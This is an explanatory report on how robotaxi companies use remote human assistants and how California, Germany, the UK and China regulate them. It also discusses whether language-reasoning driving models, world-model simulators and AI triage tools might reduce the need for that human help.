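Tesla said that such information "would necessarily reveal highly sensitive trade secrets", according to Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, suspects that companies keep quiet because the figures would show how far they are from truly autonomous vehicles.

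The claim of trade secrecy seems weak, at least for a single figure such as requests per mile. Cruise published one in 2023, and it is hard to see how a rival could have used it to build a better car. A fairer reason for the companies' reluctance is that people would probably misread the number, since many requests come from cars that aren't stuck. A regulator could deal with that by defining what to count, and could collect the figures in confidence if necessary.

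The inquiry also found that only Waymo uses assistants abroad. About half work in two cities in the Philippines, and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Only its US-based Event Response Team may prompt a stopped car to creep forward.

Tesla told the California Public Utilities Commission that American staff know local road rules better, have better network connections and are less vulnerable to cyberattack. Tesla competes with Waymo. By its own account, Tesla's service still used human drivers in the cars as well as remote operators, so it relied less on the remote staff being right.

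Waymo requires its remote assistants in the Philippines to hold a Philippine driving licence, but not an American one, and says it trains them in US road law. Senator Edward J. Markey's office considers a foreign licence no substitute for an American one, because road rules differ between countries and an American licence shows that its holder has passed a test on the US rules.

That is a reasonable minimum, but it wouldn't guarantee much. Individual states issue American licences, so an assistant in Novi with a Michigan licence may be advising a car in Texas. Markey's office asks whether the assistant in the Austin school-bus case had a US licence. That assistant worked in Novi, so requiring the job to be done in the United States would not have prevented the mistake. Testing assistants on the exact rules they will apply in each state would be more relevant than checking which country issued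 their licence.

Motional waives its driving licence requirement for a few assistants who can't get one because of a physical disability. A driving test checks both knowledge of the rules and the ability to control a car, but a remote assistant needs only knowledge of the rules.

### What Congress has done since

Members of both parties have raised this concern. Buddy Carter, a Republican congressman, asked the Transportation Department in February 2026 to investigate Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines. Markey, a Democrat, urged NHTSA to investigate the whole industry's remote assistance and said he was working on a bill to regulate it, according to Blasting News' *Veicoli autonomi, Markey denuncia 'grave mancanza di trasparenza'* (2026). It is unclear whether he has introduced the bill. His office found no federal standards for remote assistance.

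Two other federal proposals are related. In July 2026 Representative Kevin Mullin introduced one of them, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, which would set national standards to keep driverless cars from obstructing emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). The bill could affect remote staff, since emergency crews often have to deal with them, but it isn't mainly about the advice they give cars.

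The SELF DRIVE Act, which two House members released as a draft in January 2026, would override state restrictions on automated vehicles. In FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking*, lawyer Adam Raviv expects the bill to cut the patchwork of state rules "to tatters". If Congress passed it without a federal rule on remote assistance, the bill might remove some of the few existing requirements.

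### California's rules for remote staff

California has the most detailed of those requirements. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted them on 28 April 2026, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The requirements cover both test cars and commercial services, and some take effect after the adoption date.

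The California DMV separates remote assistants from remote drivers much as J3016 does. A remote driver needs a state permit and must have held a valid licence for the past three years, with no more than one violation point and no at-fault crash that injured or killed anyone. A drink-driving conviction in the past ten years also disqualifies a person.

A remote assistant needs a valid driving licence, plus training and certification for each type of request. The rules don't specify where the licence must be issued, but companies must record which jurisdiction issued it. This suggests that the DMV expected some licences from elsewhere, so Waymo's Philippine staff seem to qualify. Assistants must also be able to stop the car and keep it stopped, and they must obey police instructions during a traffic stop.

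The California DMV originally proposed permits for remote assistants too. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, it dropped the idea after comments that assistants don't perform the driving task. It also thought individual permits would burden companies unnecessarily, because assistants change jobs often.

The first of those reasons is open to challenge, but the companies have the better reading of California's rule. The state defines a remote driver as someone who performs "part or all" of the driving task in real time. J3016 includes noticing what is on the road in that task, so an assistant in Manila who reads a traffic light for the car arguably performs part of it. But the definition's examples are braking, steering, accelerating and changing gear, and the state separately defines giving "information or advice" as assistance. Koopman could fairly reply that the rule separates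 driving from assistance in the wrong place.

If the San Francisco crash had happened under these rules, the police could have sent a notice about the red light to the manufacturer, not the assistant. Within 30 seconds, emergency workers must also be able to reach remote staff who know the car's situation, by telephone or a voice link at the car. Digital Policy Alert dates the emergency provisions to 1 July 2026.

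The DMV also requires a "safety case", a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system doesn't pose an unreasonable risk. For driverless cars, the safety case must explain what triggers a request for help, what the assistant sees, how long responses take and how the company trains its staff. It must also state average and maximum latencies, which Aurora and Tesla declined to give Markey. The public may never see these details because California law protects confidential business information.

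Even so, the required description doesn't include how often cars ask for help. The DMV collects data on "immobilizations", but it counts a stop in a traffic lane only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it away, in person or remotely. A car that an assistant frees with advice doesn't count, so a company could report very few immobilizations even if its cars asked for help every few miles.

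The Public Utilities Commission considers remote staff in terms of passenger safety. It licenses the ride service and requires companies to submit a passenger safety plan, but relies on the DMV's permits for driving safety.

### Other countries' rules

Germany gives the remote person more formal duties. Under its 2021 law, a Level 4 vehicle must bring itself to a minimal risk condition if continuing would mean breaking a traffic rule, and must then inform the technical supervisor. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the car between requests. Shi and colleagues explain that before the car moves again, the supervisor must investigate why it stopped and whether it needed to, and document the findings. California's rules for assistants don't include this step.

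In the San Francisco example, the failure under German law would be the vehicle's as well as the supervisor's, because the law requires vehicles to refuse dangerous manoeuvres, as the companies say their cars do. This would apply even though a car that can't read the light has little basis for rejecting the supervisor's answer.

Germany's remote-driving ordinance is a separate set of temporary exceptions to the ordinary traffic rules. Someone who steers from a distance is clearly performing the driving task, so there is little dispute over labels.

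Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a licensed operator has to detect and deal with problems during trips with nobody on board who could take over. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. The Act makes it an offence for licensed companies to give regulators false safety information or withhold what they must disclose, so a company could not decline to provide required information, as the seven did with Markey.

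In China, both national guidance and city rules apply. Trial guidance from the Ministry of Transport in December 2023 allows driverless taxis to use remote safety staff in approved areas, with at least one person for every three cars. WeRide's figure of 40 cars per assistant is hard to reconcile with that minimum. Local rules may have changed since the guidance, or the two ratios may cover different jobs.

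| Rules | Who must be reachable | What the remote person needs | Who pays for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| California DMV | Remote staff, within 30 seconds for emergency workers | A driving licence and training for each type of request | Ordinary injury law decides; a company must show it can pay $5 million |
| Germany, 2021 law | The technical supervisor, when the car reports a problem | An engineering or similar technical qualification, though other staff may do some tasks | The vehicle's keeper, without proof of fault; insurance must also cover the supervisor |
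| UK, 2024 Act | The licensed operator | Left to later regulations | The insurer pays first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault |
| China, 2023 guidance and Shenzhen's 2022 rules | Remote safety staff | Training | In Shenzhen, the owner or manager, who can then claim against the manufacturer |

Under the German, British and Shenzhen rules, the injured cyclist would avoid most of the argument about who was driving. The cyclist would claim against the keeper, the insurer or the owner, and the companies could then divide the cost among themselves. In California, the cyclist would more likely have to show that someone was negligent or that the system was defective, so the car's records and the assistant's reply would matter much more.

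The UN's regulation on automated driving systems deals with approving vehicles. It requires manufacturers to provide a safety case and evidence of how they manage safety, but leaves compensation to national law.

### Safety case or customer service

The laws also differ in whether they treat remote help as part of the car's safety or as a service to passengers. German law clearly treats it as part of safety, since the technical supervisor has legal duties whenever the car stops. UK law comes close by making an operator responsible for problems during the trip. The California DMV also treats remote help as part of safety, but less completely. It includes remote assistance in the safety case, but its broader term, "remote operations support", also covers customer support and dispatching. The rules of the Public Utilities Commission, which licenses rides, are closer to treating remote help as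 customer service.

Remote help can make a car unsafe even when the car doesn't need that help for safety. The car in the San Francisco example was safe until the assistant answered. A safety case therefore has to cover the possibility of a wrong answer, even if the company regards the service as a convenience. The companies' account supports the customer-service view only in the sense that, if an ADS can always drive safely or stop by itself, the assistant is there to save passengers from waiting.

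California's list covers how quickly remote assistants respond and how the company trains them, but not how often they are wrong. The DMV can ask a company for more information after an incident, and it could reasonably require the company to report an error rate from audited answers before any incident happens.

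## Will self-driving cars stop needing human help?

If the cars soon stopped needing remote staff, licences and error rates for those staff would matter much less. Whether that happens depends on what the help is for. People now do three jobs for a driverless car. They help it avoid harm, for instance by telling it what colour a traffic light is. They help it finish its trip when it has stopped safely but can't work out how to go on. They also deal with passengers, police and breakdowns.

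A self-driving car could stop needing one of these kinds of help and still need the others. If its software always recognised trouble and found a safe place to stop, it would no longer need people to prevent harm, but it might need them more often to get moving again. Even a car that drove perfectly would need people to fix a flat tyre or calm a frightened passenger. California also requires companies to have remote staff whom emergency crews can contact, however well the cars drive.

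### The case that people will stay

Koopman writes that companies won't fully get rid of the human driver this decade, "and probably not the following decade either". He includes remote assistants in that forecast. He bases it partly on the slow pace so far. He estimates that engineers had automated about 98% of driving thirty years ago, and that they took until early 2026 to handle the last 2% on even a single cross-country drive.

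Catching enough edge cases to be acceptably safe is an easier goal, but Koopman thinks it is still "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all, because the world keeps changing and there may be too many rare events. Even a car that achieved it would sometimes get stuck in a situation it couldn't handle safely, and a person would have to free it. He is therefore more certain that cars will keep needing human help to finish trips than that they will keep needing it to avoid harm.

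He allows one exception, a major innovation in automated driving. So if the methods have changed, thirty years of slow progress are a weak guide to future progress, though they are a better reason to distrust anyone who predicts a date.

Futurism reports that Missy Cummings also thinks true autonomy is far off, but her claim is about the present. It supports predicting a long wait only if the amount of human help is falling slowly, and outsiders can't check whether it is.

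In *You, Me, and the AV* (2025), Tener, Lanir and Boker report a consensus in universities and industry that cars will need remote human intervention for the foreseeable future. They cite two earlier papers for this, not a survey. They study how a remote operator could communicate with pedestrians, so they take the consensus as a starting assumption and don't test it. The consensus also covers only the foreseeable future, so it doesn't imply that cars will always need human help.

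Self-driving cars need human help for different reasons. Bad weather can obscure the car's view, or an animal may block the road. In other cases, the car may interpret the scene correctly but need permission to cross a solid line. A change in the traffic rules could remove the need for that permission without any improvement in the software.

Some of the people who predict that self-driving cars will keep needing human help also profit from providing it. Tener and colleagues name Ottopia, Phantom Auto and DriveU as companies that develop remote-operation systems for other firms' vehicles. The opposing forecasts come largely from companies that sell autonomous driving, so neither side's confidence is strong evidence without figures to support it.

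### What executives expected in 2022

In September 2022, in interviews published by The National, Reuters asked several executives whether companies would ever stop using remote supervisors. Kyle Vogt of Cruise answered, "I don't know why I'd ever want to get rid of that", saying that customers had peace of mind knowing a human was there. It was the first time Cruise had acknowledged a long-term need for remote staff. But Vogt was describing a service to passengers, which a company might keep even if its cars never got stuck.

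Koosha Kaveh, who ran Imperium Drive, expected edge cases to become less common as predictable robot cars replaced human drivers, but never to disappear. He said cars would still not be completely autonomous decades later. His company was using remote operators for cars in the English city of Milton Keynes. James Routh of AB Dynamics, a vehicle-testing company, estimated that there were tens of billions of potential edge cases. He doubted that remote supervision would work on fast, open roads, because people might not react quickly enough.

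All seven companies that Markey questioned in 2026 confirmed that people still help their self-driving cars. This supports the executives and counts against Elon Musk, who answered "this year" when asked for a self-driving timetable in June 2022. However, the four years since then are too short a period to test a claim about decades.

The other predictions were less accurate. Mike Wagner, whose company Edge Case Research advises developers on risk, predicted that the industry would either succeed or disappear within two years, but Waymo was still operating after that. Routh was right that people at a distance react too slowly in an emergency, but robotaxi companies avoided the problem by having the car handle fast reactions itself.

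Vogt also said that Cruise's cars relied on humans less than 1% of the time. A year later, Cruise put the share at 2–4%. The company may have counted the two shares differently, but they don't show a decline, and Cruise lost its driverless permits in California before it could show one.

### What the companies claim now

Tesla told Markey that its remote operators take direct control only "in rare cases", but that doesn't show whether they are doing so less often over time. Musk claimed in January 2026 that Tesla's robotaxis were driving in Austin with no safety monitor on board. According to Futurism, Electrek then reported that Tesla appeared to have people following the cars in another vehicle.

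Waymo does claim a trend, since it told Markey that its requests per mile had fallen, but it gave no rates.

Motional expects its remote system to need less direct human intervention as it learns from past cases, but doesn't promise that the need will end. A roboticist at the company compares the remaining problems to the last drops of juice in an orange, which "probably aren't worth the effort". On this view, human helpers stay because they cost less than solving the rarest problems, which fits the low cost of remote help per mile.

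### Cars that reason in words

Koopman argues that machine learning has no common sense and imitates it inconsistently. Several developers hope to provide something like common sense with vision-language-action models, which describe in words what matters in a scene and then choose a path. The language part was trained on far more than driving records, so it may be able to interpret a scene that no test car has recorded.

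In NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a language model receives camera images and the car's recent motion and writes a short explanation, for example that the car should move right to avoid construction barriers. A smaller network then turns the images, the motion and the explanation into a path for the next 6.4 seconds. NVIDIA trained the model on 700,000 video segments with explanations attached, then rewarded it for good explanations, for paths that matched them and for safe driving.

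A model can get better at explaining a scene without driving more consistently with its explanation. When NVIDIA rewarded only the explanations, their average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the share of paths that matched the explanation fell from 62% to 53%. Adding a reward for matching raised that share to 85%.

In *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, Seo and Joa (2026) controlled how strongly the explanation influenced the path in a later model in the series. Their system computes each step of the path with and without the explanation, and small networks set how strongly to favour the version that uses it. Motional's researchers worked with the University of California, Los Angeles, to build a dataset and benchmark for such reasoning, which *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes.

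Researchers test these models in several ways. In a closed-loop test, the model drives a simulated car, and each action changes what it sees next. In an open-loop test, the model plans a path for a recorded scene but doesn't drive it. Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025) is an open-loop test built from 4,021 real recordings (about 12 hours) of situations that make up less than 0.03% of driving. It scores each plan against paths that people have rated. In NVIDIA's *Physical AI AV Reasoning Challenge* (2026), the model only writes an explanation of a rare recorded scene, and a second model scores from 0 to 1 how well the explanation matches a reference answer.

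| Test | Does the model drive? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 75 hard simulated scenarios (2025) | Yes, for 20 seconds each | Left the road in 11%, against 17% for a model without written reasoning |
| 300 simulated scenes (October 2026) | Yes, for 10 seconds each | Passed 262 with adjusted reasoning, 252 with ordinary reasoning and 243 with the reasoning removed |
| 913 simulated scenes (August 2026) | Yes | AlpaSim score of 1.50 for Alpamayo 2 Super, against 1.37 for an earlier model |
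| Waymo's hidden test of rare real scenes (October 2026) | No, it only plans | 8.135, against 8.079 for the best earlier published method |
| NVIDIA's reasoning benchmark (August 2026) | No, it only explains | 0.433 for Alpamayo 2 Super, against 0.502 for GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model |

These results come from simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives, not from driverless cars on the road. The comparison also leaves out Waymo's own driving system, so the results don't measure the best software in use.

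Written reasoning seems to help. In Seo and Joa's test, at-fault collisions fell from 21 without it to 13 with it, and to 7 when they adjusted its influence. They ran each scene only once per setting, so chance may explain part of the difference. *Alpamayo-R1* left the road less often, but the difference in its rate of close encounters, 3% against 4%, was well within the margin of error. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that results on Waymo's test varied more for models with language than for those without it, so adding language doesn't guarantee better driving.

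The AlpaSim score also shows that the open models still need much improvement. NVIDIA's 2025 paper defines it as the average number of kilometres between events such as leaving the road or coming too close to another road user. If the definition hasn't changed, Alpamayo 2 Super averages one such event every 1.5 kilometres in these scenes. The scenes are meant to be difficult, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary driving.

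A car passes Seo and Joa's test if it goes ten seconds without an at-fault collision or leaving the road. A car that simply stopped could pass, so the test is evidence about avoiding harm, but we can't infer from it how often a car would finish its trip.

### Time, computing power and knowing when to ask

GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, explained rare road scenes better than a model NVIDIA had built for driving. This is evidence that machines can reason about unfamiliar scenes. General models have improved quickly, and some of that improvement apparently carries over to driving. A forecast that depends on machines never understanding a worker holding a stop sign looks much weaker than it did in 2022.

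A car has to reason quickly on the computer it carries. In road tests, *Alpamayo-R1* took 99 milliseconds to produce a plan, during which a car at 30 miles per hour covers 1.3 metres, so written reasoning isn't necessarily too slow. NVIDIA lists its newer, much larger model, *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), as having 34 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and using over 70 gigabytes of memory on a data-centre processor.

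According to NVIDIA, developers can use the large model as a teacher for compact models that run inside the vehicle. The important question is then how much of the large model's ability the compact model retains. It might copy its teacher well in common scenes but fail to do so in rare ones, because rare scenes contribute so little to average error.

The harder problem is that a car that reasons about its driving may not detect its own mistakes. If it generates a plausible but wrong explanation for changing lanes, it has little basis for requesting help. Seo and Joa cite research in which fewer than half of a driving model's explanations matched the scene. In one of their own examples, the explanation called for a lane change that wasn't possible on that road, and the unadjusted model followed it.

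The model's best version still failed in 38 of the 300 scenes. The pass rate doesn't measure how many of those failures the model would have flagged in advance, which is what matters for remote assistance. A model that failed more often but always stopped and alerted a remote operator might need more staff but be safer.

### Practising on generated roads

Developers can also address rare events by generating simulated examples with a world model. This is a network that has learned how scenes look and change, and can produce new ones in response to a driver's actions. Waymo (2026) built its version on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. It then trained the model further to produce both camera images and readings from lidar, the laser sensor that measures distance.

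With Waymo's model, an engineer can create a scene by describing it in words, rearranging the road and the traffic, or feeding in dashcam video. The driving software then operates in the scene, and the model generates new sensor data as the car moves. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex. OmniDreams, a similar model from NVIDIA, can generate the view of a right turn at a junction where the recorded car drove straight on.

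Simulators based on videos from around the world answer Koopman's old objection, that simulation tests only what somebody has thought of, better than simulators based on a fleet's own recordings could, because the videos contain many things that a robotaxi has never encountered. But someone still has to choose which of countless possible scenes to generate, and practice in a simulated flood helps only if the simulated sensor data resemble data from a real flood.

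NVIDIA also offers tools for training a model in a simulator, where it learns from the results of its own actions. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* (2026) argues that this exposes compounding errors that training on fixed recordings misses.

Waymo published no measurement of how much its world model reduces failures, either on real roads or on a benchmark. In February 2026, its examples of scenes generated by the model included a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. In April, a Waymo car drove into a real flood in San Antonio. This shows that a company can generate a simulated hazard before its cars can handle the real one. It doesn't prove the method useless, because the car did detect the water and we don't know whether Waymo had trained its software on generated floods.

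### When software answers the request

Software might also take over the remote assistant's job. Brettin and colleagues quote the J3016 standard, which defines remote assistance as coming from "a remotely located human". If a model in a data centre identified which lane was closed by cones and sent that information to the car, it wouldn't count as remote assistance under this definition, although the car would still be getting help from outside.

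Running a model in a data centre avoids some of the limits on reasoning inside the car. A car that has stopped in front of cones can usually wait several seconds, which is enough time to get an answer from a model far too large to fit on board. This would still depend on the mobile network, and it wouldn't help if the car didn't request help.

Current systems mostly support the human operator. *FleetAgent* (2026) describes a model that rates how urgently each car in a fleet needs intervention and explains the scene in words. This is meant to help operators understand the situation faster when they switch from one car to another. Its developers built a test set from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, by pairing human driving plans with flawed ones, so the benchmark doesn't use live requests. Motional's path-drawing model likewise proposes a path for a human agent to approve.

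No company seems to have published results from a service in which AI answers cars' requests for help without human review. A model trained on the same recordings as the car's software may have the same gaps, whereas a person looking at a confusing scene will probably make different errors from the car's. A different company's model, or one trained mainly on other material, might give a better second opinion.

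This weakens the argument that people will always be needed. Kaveh may be right that the number of edge cases will never reach zero, but that means only that cars will sometimes need help. A machine could provide that help in most of those cases, or even all of them. Passengers may still prefer a person, as Vogt assumed, and someone has to go to the car when a wheel comes off.

### Fewer requests per mile, more requests in total

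Waymo's claim of fewer requests per mile is compatible with Koopman's view that growth will bring more trouble from edge cases. Waymo had 3,000 cars in February 2026 and 4,488 in November. If each car drove as far as before, requests per mile would have had to fall by a third to keep the total number of requests steady. Waymo's published count of autonomous miles rose from nearly 200 million in February to 270 million in September (Waymo, 2026).

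Neither trend shows whether the need is permanent. Suppose a fleet needs human help once every 10 miles and halves that rate every year. After ten years, its cars would need help about once every 10,000 miles, which is roughly a year's driving for many people. If the fleet drove 4 million miles a week, it would still make about 390 requests in that time. The company could describe such cars as practically independent, even though Koopman could still see a continuing need for people.

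### Measurements that would tell the sides apart

Companies could collect most of the missing evidence from their existing logs.

| Measurement | Result that favours a lasting need | Result that favours a fading need |
|---|---|---|
| Human-answered requests per mile, with the same rule for when cars ask | Levels off as the fleet's mileage grows | Keeps falling steeply |
| Serious mistakes per mile in which the car never asked | Stay level or rise while requests fall | Fall along with requests |
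| Share of stuck cars that free themselves correctly if staff wait before answering | Stays low for unfamiliar scenes | Rises with each software version |
| Accuracy of AI answers and human answers to the same requests | People do clearly better on rare, serious questions | AI does at least as well on those questions |

A count of how often cars ask for help needs a fixed rule, because a company could otherwise lower the count by changing when its cars ask. One solution is to keep a set of old requests and test each new version of the software on them. The set would also need fresh requests that the developers hadn't used for training, or a good result might only mean that the software had learned the old answers. Several years of figures should be enough to show whether the tail of rare situations is long or short.

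Delaying the answers would be a fairly direct experiment, but a company could run it only where a waiting car wouldn't block anyone, so the result would apply to quiet streets and not to freeways.

The company could compare AI with people by recording the model's answer before a human agent replies, acting only on the human's answer, and having reviewers check both later. This would test the model on real requests without putting anyone at risk. As with audits of human answers, reviewers would need a separate sample of questions about school buses and red lights.

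None of these measurements covers calls about passengers, police or breakdowns. For those, a company would have to count how many calls software settled without a person and how many required someone to go to the car. Emergency crews must also be able to reach remote staff, and regulators would have to decide whether software can fill that role.
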